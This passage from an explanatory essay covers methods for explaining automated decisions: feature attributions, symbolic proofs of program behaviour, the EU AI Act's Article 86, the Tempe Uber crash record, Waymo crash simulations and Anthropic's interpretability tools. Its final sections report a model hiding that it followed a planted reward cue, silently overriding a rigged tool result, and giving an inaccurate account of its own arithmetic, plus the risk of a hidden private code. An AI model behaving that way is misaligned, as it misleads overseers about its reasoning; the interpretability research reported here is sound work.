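A coin flip reaches this limit by scoring 0.5 on both measures. Always giving the same answer also reaches it, scoring 1 on one measure and 0 on the other.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions might work better on real systems. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range, measured how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the system's behaviour for inputs close to the applicant's sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images.

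Some situations escape the theorem. If the system is linear, meaning that each feature has a fixed weight, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a tiny enough change, the gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own values) also gives the right answer. For larger changes, an investigator can simply run the system many times. Suppose its output can't change faster than some rate L, and she wants to know whether moving one feature within a range δ ever changes the output by at least ε. With n randomly chosen values, she detects such a change with probability

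1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never reports one that isn't there. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. Cases with many features are much more expensive, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

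Attributions correctly divide the gap between an applicant and a baseline, but treating that division as advice about what to change is a mistake.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. For instance, income and rent tend to rise together, so one credit model may rely on income while an equally accurate one relies on rent. A customer's list of "most important factors" could therefore change after the company retrains its system, even if the decisions stay almost the same.

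### Proving what a program would have done

Repeated runs test only the inputs someone chose. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) use logical proof to cover the inputs in between. An investigator can use their tool, soid, to answer questions about what a decision program did, might have done and would have done.

The investigator starts from the program's log, which records the inputs at the moment of the decision. She then relaxes some of them, for example by allowing any income from 0 to 2,000 euros a month. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the relaxed inputs. Wherever the program branches, the tool follows every possible path and records its conditions. This produces a logical formula for the program's behaviour across the whole range. A solver then searches the range for an input that disproves the investigator's claim. It either finds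 one, which she can inspect, or proves that there is none.

An investigator can ask a "might" question to find out whether at least one altered input leads to a given decision, or a "would" question to find out whether all of them do. In the phone example, the investigator could ask whether the company would have refused the customer at every income up to 2,000 euros, even with a stable address. A yes would cover every income in that range, while a sample of test runs would cover only the incomes tested.

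Judson and colleagues tried this on a crash between two simulated cars. The other car was signalling a right turn, so the self-driving car entered the junction without having the right of way. The other car then went straight on and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car. The standard one lost reward for crashing and gained some for speed, the impatient one gained reward only for speed, and the pathological one gained reward mainly for causing crashes. All three entered the junction in the same way, so the record of the crash could not distinguish them. The answers to two "would" questions did:

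| Version | Would it enter whatever the other car signalled? | Would it also do so wherever the other car was within a set range? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |

The pathological car sometimes waited, which is consistent with luring another car into its path. Judson and colleagues infer "purpose" from this kind of outward behavior. They point out that courts can't replay a person's thoughts either, so they infer intent from what the person did. The proofs establish how each car would act, but not how it computed its decision.

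The method also covers the software around a learned model. In another test, a program calculated body mass index from pounds and inches, although its code was written for kilograms and metres. A decision tree then labelled a patient low-risk. The tree was correct, so an explanation of the tree alone would not have revealed the error. The tool analysed the entire program and found in about four seconds that some other weight would have led to a high-risk label.

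The tool's main limit is the number of possible paths through a program. When only the other car's signal could vary, there were three paths, and each question took about eight seconds. Allowing a range of positions as well raised the number of paths to 19 and the time to between two and five minutes. In a neural network, every unit that replaces a negative sum with zero acts as a branch, so 20 such units can create about a million combinations. Judson and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, which would probably need solvers designed for them. The tool also assumes that the program involves no chance. For a language model, the investigator would have to compare rates over many runs.

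A proof also applies only to the program that the investigator receives. If the company used different software to make the decision, or its log is wrong, even a rigorous answer may be irrelevant to that decision. CK's case shows that this is a practical worry, since the score the company sent her did not fit the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

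Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

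Article 86 could help people whom the GDPR leaves out. The right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions an employee makes after considering the system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* emphasises that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that built it. In a case like CK's, the deployer would probably be the phone operator. An operator that buys scores from another company may have no access to the formula or the weights, so it would have to get an explanation from the supplier or test how the scores change with different inputs.

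The starting date is not entirely clear. Digital Policy Alert reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI*.

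On a cautious reading, a refused customer can rely on Article 86 from 2 December 2027. The article applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes the postponed provisions as the ones that define the legal framework for such systems. However, Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. Until December 2027, the GDPR gives her the firmer claim, provided that the decision was fully automated.

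## The 2018 Tempe crash and crashes re-run in simulation

Dun & Bradstreet Austria disclosed almost nothing about how it had scored CK. Investigators of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had much more information because the car's software had recorded how it classified the victim and where it predicted she would go.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was driving itself through Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber had fitted it with an experimental driving system and put an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a point with no crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System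 and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the software recorded

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the stages in which Uber's system worked. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects around the SUV. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the SUV's, the software changed its driving plan or braked.

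Uber gave the investigators the recorded values, and they built a timeline from them:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
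| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Employee takes the wheel |

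The SUV slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a junction where its planned route turned right, not because of the pedestrian.

### How the software lost her path

To predict that a pedestrian was crossing the road, the software needed data on how the person's position was changing. Two detections a second apart, the second four feet closer to the SUV's lane, would have been enough. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history. That left it with only one position, so it predicted that the object would stay there.

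When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned the object the wrong goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue in that lane. For about four seconds, its predictions therefore switched between an object standing beside the SUV's lane and one travelling parallel to the SUV, neither of which the SUV would hit.

Classifying the woman correctly might not have been enough either. The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. At one point the NTSB writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, in which the missing crosswalk affects the goal and not the classification.

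### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the "bicycle" was in the SUV's path and that only emergency braking could prevent a collision. It then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, unless the employee took over first. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

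The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s² and increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. When the delay ended, it braked if doing so within these limits could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, it sounded the alert and began this gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman.

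Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little, except that the employee would have heard the alert a second earlier. The collision was already unavoidable within the braking limits 1.2 seconds before impact, so the second rule would have prevented hard braking anyway. This is another case of preemption, like the morphine overdose.

Going by the speeds in the table, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Even without the two rules, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the software could only increase braking gradually. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to between 17 and 18 mph. Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second.

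### How far the record goes

The investigators could learn all of this without restaging the crash because they had a runtime explanation, which combined values saved during the run with the rules Uber's engineers had written for using them. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but no number of other trips could have shown how the software classified this woman on this trip.

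However, the explanation covers only the output of each stage. The timeline shows the classification changing from vehicle to other and back, but not why. To find that out, someone would have had to examine the classifier, which was probably a learned model. The rule that discarded her path was easier to explain because Uber's engineers could state it in a sentence.

The record also came from the company under investigation. The NTSB found that the speeds and other vehicle movements in it matched data from Volvo's recorders, but those recorders held no classifications. The group responsible for the NTSB's factual report included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo.

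Even a full account of the software would not have fully explained the crash. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to supervise the people in its test cars.

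### The same crash with different software

Uber later simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

This shows whether the September software would have hit her, but not why the March software did or which change made the difference. By September, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after a new classification and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. But the new version also classified the woman correctly, so the result doesn't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough. To test that, Uber could have re-run the March software with only the tracking-history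 rule changed.

Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory-installed collision warnings and automatic emergency braking would have responded to the woman. Uber's system switched these features off whenever it was driving, because Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo tested 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The simulated SUV missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

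Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives Volvo's result some support. Thatcham sent a standard 2017 XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. These results are good evidence that Uber had removed a useful safeguard, but they don't show how Uber's software processed the scene.

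A replay comes closer to explaining a run if it uses the software that was running at the time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes such replays at Waymo, a driverless taxi company. When a human took over from the system during testing, Waymo restarted the same software version from the recorded position, speed and sensor data to see what the car would have done by itself. Even then, the simulated car soon departs from the recorded path, and the simulation has to supply other drivers' reactions.

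### Replacing the driver in 72 fatal crashes

Investigators can also re-run a crash in simulation with a different driver. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, simulated how the company's software would have driven in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated its taxis. They identified 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing that the work was for Waymo or that it would be used in simulations.

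The researchers left out roles that Waymo's car could not sensibly take over, such as motorcyclists and lorry drivers, and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes. The software replaced the initiator, the person whose unexpected action started the sequence, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39.

The researchers put Waymo's software in the original driver's place and timed its car's approach so that it would collide with the other vehicle if neither reacted. Without this timing, there would often have been no crash to test. If the human had been speeding, for instance, Waymo's car would have reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle by luck. The other vehicle followed its reconstructed course without trying to avoid a collision. Because the software and the simulator both involve some chance, the researchers ran each case five times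 and counted the worst result.

| Role that Waymo's software took | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path, and the software reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%. The software avoided a collision in all ten responder cases involving pedestrians, nine of whom were crossing outside a crosswalk or against the traffic signal.

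The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because software that reliably follows the rules will not repeat the mistakes of the drivers it replaced, who had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without leaving enough room. The crashes also all came from human drivers, so the set can't include crashes that only software would cause, such as one in which the software keeps changing its classification of a pedestrian. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

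The outcome also depends on how the simulation models other road users. Simulating the other driver as unresponsive makes Waymo's task harder, since real drivers often brake before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that in two existing programs for generating crashes, drivers mostly sped up as they approached the collision, while drivers in real crashes braked harder and harder. A car may therefore fail in these simulations because the other drivers behave in ways that real drivers would not.

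### An imaginary attentive driver

Drivers who had fatal crashes are a weak benchmark, so Waymo also compares its software with a modelled human who is sober and always watching the hazard, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated both in 16 responder conflicts from Chandler. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the modelled human prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The researchers acknowledge that no real driver is always so attentive.

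The simulation compares only how Waymo's car and a modelled human respond once the emergency begins. According to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness*, an account on Waymo's website, the modelled human "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation, so it approaches the hazard just as Waymo's car did. This isolates the quality of the reaction but doesn't test whether a careful person would have approached differently.

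It also means that the benchmark can change when the software does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes more than 13,000 test scenarios, gives an example in which a new software release slowed down in some situations where the previous one had passed. This led to more simulated collisions, but it also changed when the modelled human began evasive action. The software can therefore improve relative to the modelled human without improving in absolute terms.

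### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child walked to the pavement, and Waymo called emergency services.

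KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Waymo's claim that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That speed is for a simulated driver, whereas 17 and 6 mph were the car's actual speeds. If the 14 mph figure is right, the car's quick reaction spared the child a much harder impact.

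But the figure is sensitive to small assumptions. If the car and the human both start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, at about 8 m/s², the human hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph because they start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. A slightly faster modelled reaction would noticeably lower the human's impact speed.

The approach speed matters even more. The description fits NIEON, so the model probably approached at the same 17 mph as Waymo's car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of them, and someone approaching at 12 mph could not have hit the child at 14 mph.

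Waymo also had an obvious interest in the answer. It built the car, held the sensor data, ran the model and published the result while regulators were starting to investigate. Peer review of the model's general method does not check the inputs Waymo used for this collision. An independent investigator would need Waymo's data to re-run the comparison with different reaction times and approach speeds.

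At the end of January 2026, NHTSA's investigation was a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, in which the agency decides whether to look further. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that it and the Highway Patrol had met with Waymo and reviewed the incident. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the NTSB had opened separate investigations into incidents involving Waymo cars in Austin, Texas.

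### Asking a simulator why a car changed lanes

Someone has to decide which changes to simulate, and in a busy traffic scene there are many candidates. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave this job to a language model. Their system, AXIS, takes a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and lets the model query a driving simulator for up to ten rounds before it writes an explanation. The model has four kinds of query:

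| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Puts a new vehicle in the scene, with a starting point and a destination |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out and runs the scene again |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle do something else from a chosen moment, such as stay in its lane |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a chosen moment |

In one example, the model first queries the simulator about vehicle 1, which was moving into vehicle 0's lane. When the model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. The model then restores vehicle 1 and forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, which is slower and less safe. A final check shows that vehicle 2 was giving way and had no influence. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation of the same manoeuvre was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

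Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five had normal driving, two had another vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded each explanation against one written by the researchers. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's destination and next action, choosing from four options each time, as Gyevnár and colleagues' 2025 preprint specifies. The figures show the results without and then with the simulator:

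| Model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Right destination | Right next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the grader got 56% of the destinations and 53% of the next actions right, so some explanations made its predictions worse. The gains in correctness are consistent across models but modest compared with the uncertainty, which is around 0.3 points on most scores. The gains may also be inflated because, for each question, the researchers reported the AXIS explanation from the round that scored best. The researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with people.

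AXIS did well at finding the relevant causes in the five scenarios with normal driving. In the scenarios with irrational behavior, the models never tried making a vehicle behave irrationally, apparently because they treated every vehicle as following the rules. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might choose better queries. But a simulator can test only the changes it is given, one altered scene per query, whereas a logical proof can cover a whole range of scenes.

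The simulator also has to match the real system. In these experiments the vehicles' planning software was part of the simulator, so a re-run showed what that software would do. For a car on the road, investigators would need the company's software or a good imitation of it.

AXIS could not have produced the Tempe timeline, even with Uber's exact software. Its queries add vehicles, remove them, or change their behavior. They might have shown that the SUV failed to brake for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but none of them reveals how the software classified an object or whether it kept the object's history.

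### When one network does all the driving

The Tempe record was readable because engineers had divided the system into modules. Each module passed its results to the next in terms that people had chosen, such as "bicycle" or "stationary", and the software saved these results. Scanlon and colleagues similarly describe Waymo's 2021 system as interdependent modules for perception, prediction of other road users' behaviour, and planning.

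An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. The network's intermediate values are activations, which nobody has labelled. If such a system had been driving in Tempe, investigators could have saved every activation and still been unable to fill in the timeline's columns for classification and predicted path. They would have known what the sensors picked up and that the car did not brake.

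With an end-to-end network, the investigators would also have lost an easy way to test their explanation. In a modular system, they can replace the changing classifications with "pedestrian", leave everything else alone, and run only the later stages. If the car now brakes, the classifications made the difference. In an end-to-end network, they would first have to find where the network represents the pedestrian, if it does so in any one place. Until then, they could only change the scene, for example by removing the bicycle or moving the woman to a crosswalk, and see whether the car brakes.

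Modules can, however, discard information where they connect, which is how Uber's system lost the woman's path. A single network has no hand-written rule that deletes an object's history when its classification changes. It may still lose track of a pedestrian, but the cause would be in its learned weights instead of in a rule that an engineer can look up and correct.

Developers can train an end-to-end network to output classifications and predicted paths as well as driving commands. A log of those outputs would look much like Uber's but might not include what determined the driving. The network might classify an object as a pedestrian but steer based on something else, just as a language model's chain of thought can omit what determined its answer. To rely on such a log, an investigator would have to change the network's internal representation of the pedestrian and check that both the classification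 and the driving change.

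## Tracing a language model's addition through its internals

Language models pose the same problem as end-to-end driving networks, because investigators can save every activation without knowing what any of them stands for. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a way to label some of a model's internal values and trace how they affect each other. They tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, and one of their examples was the sum 36 + 59.

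### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this sum along two paths at once.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Some parts of the model respond to adding a number near 57. They feed a part that responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That part feeds another that responds to sums near 92.

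The other path finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, then uses something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5.

Neither result determines the sum by itself. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and many numbers end in 5. But 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5, since the next ones are 85 and 105. The last layers of the model combine the two results and output 95.

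The table is there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a unit receives a value f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active when they add up to more than zero. For any such unit,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate component, such as one that responds only to particular pairs of digits.

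### From units to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the researchers found these paths. They could not simply label the model's units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units.

They therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers of units, using a much larger number of substitutes called features. A feature computes a weighted sum of the model's values at one layer and is active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusted the features to minimise

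(size of the imitation error)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

added up over all layers, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most features inactive at any given moment, which tends to make each one specific enough to label. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or word fragment).

To label a feature, a researcher usually reads the passages of text that activate it. For addition, the team could be more thorough, so they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 shows up as a regular grid of points, and a feature for sums near 92 as a diagonal band.

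Swapping the units for features gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention steps that move information between tokens. The researchers tested replacements for a smaller research model with 18 layers, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best one's top prediction matched that model's 50% of the time. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a replacement that disagrees this often can't be used in place of the original.

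The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix its attention to what the original model computed on that prompt, and they add an error term wherever the features miss part of the original's values. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach it in the same way.

Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature feeds each later one. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. If the feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the feature for 6 + 9, it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so they can see what activated it.

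The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. The two paths for 36 + 59 are a simplification of what remains. The remaining graph also includes a path of intermediate precision.

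### Testing the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so at this point the two paths are only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by flipping their activations to the opposite sign, and recorded what changed:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The model answers 98 |
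| Number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Lookup of 6 + 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path does not |

The graph correctly predicted which path would break, but not always which wrong answer would result. The answer 98 was about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had read both numbers as ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

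A better test used a prompt without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for 6 + 9 in plain sums, and they noticed that it was also active in lists of academic references. In one list, the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so a volume number ending in 6 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature was doing the same job here as in plain sums.

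Lindsey and colleagues kept the attention steps fixed during interventions, so their tests would have missed any effect that works by changing what the model attends to. The way the interventions work also guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring those changes.

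### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But when the researchers traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation, they found the same features and the same two paths as before.

The interventions support the graph over the model's description, mainly because suppressing the last-digit path left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so disrupting the last digits should also have disrupted the size of the answer. The answers 98 and 91 are weaker evidence, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1.

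The description is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but it wrongly presents the rest as a sequence of steps with a carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for correct sums, which produced the two paths, and also for imitating written explanations, most of which describe carrying.

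This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer the way a chain of thought can. When an investigator asks a model why it did something, the model produces a new output, possibly by a different process from the one she is asking about.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the addition example is one of their successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of those. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

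One of the largest gaps is that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. The graph for 36 + 59 shows that information about both numbers reaches the equals sign, where the model computes the answer, but not why the model moved it there. When the crucial step is which earlier word the model attends to, the graph may miss the explanation altogether.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model and the original respond differently to the same small changes. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones.

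The features are only one way to divide up the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, found that language models represent numbers partly in repeating patterns, consistent with the clock algorithm. Both accounts could be right, just as a tiny XOR network can have thousands of valid explanations.

By late 2026, researchers outside Anthropic had more of these tools. Neuronpedia, a public platform for studying models' internals, lists a circuit-tracing project from Fudan University that aims to make attention interpretable, and a large set of ready-made features for Google's Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's researchers have also used attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Investigators can now more quickly get a first idea of what to look for, but it is less clear how far any of this has raised the success rate from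 one prompt in four.

### Describing activations in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in plain English. Their method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activations from those paragraphs alone.

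If h is the original set of numbers and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The reconstructor learns by having its error reduced directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out descriptions and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Here the reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer.

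Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received activations as input, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. After this training, the reconstructor could recover 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations from the descriptions. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

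The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers and then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They had not edited anything about which number to choose, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

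The most convincing checks used evidence from outside the method. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

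In another case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" on the original problem outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

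Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote 491. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Their conclusion seems sensible, although the graph confirms only where the number came from.

### When the descriptions are wrong

Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, meaning they state invented details as fact. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

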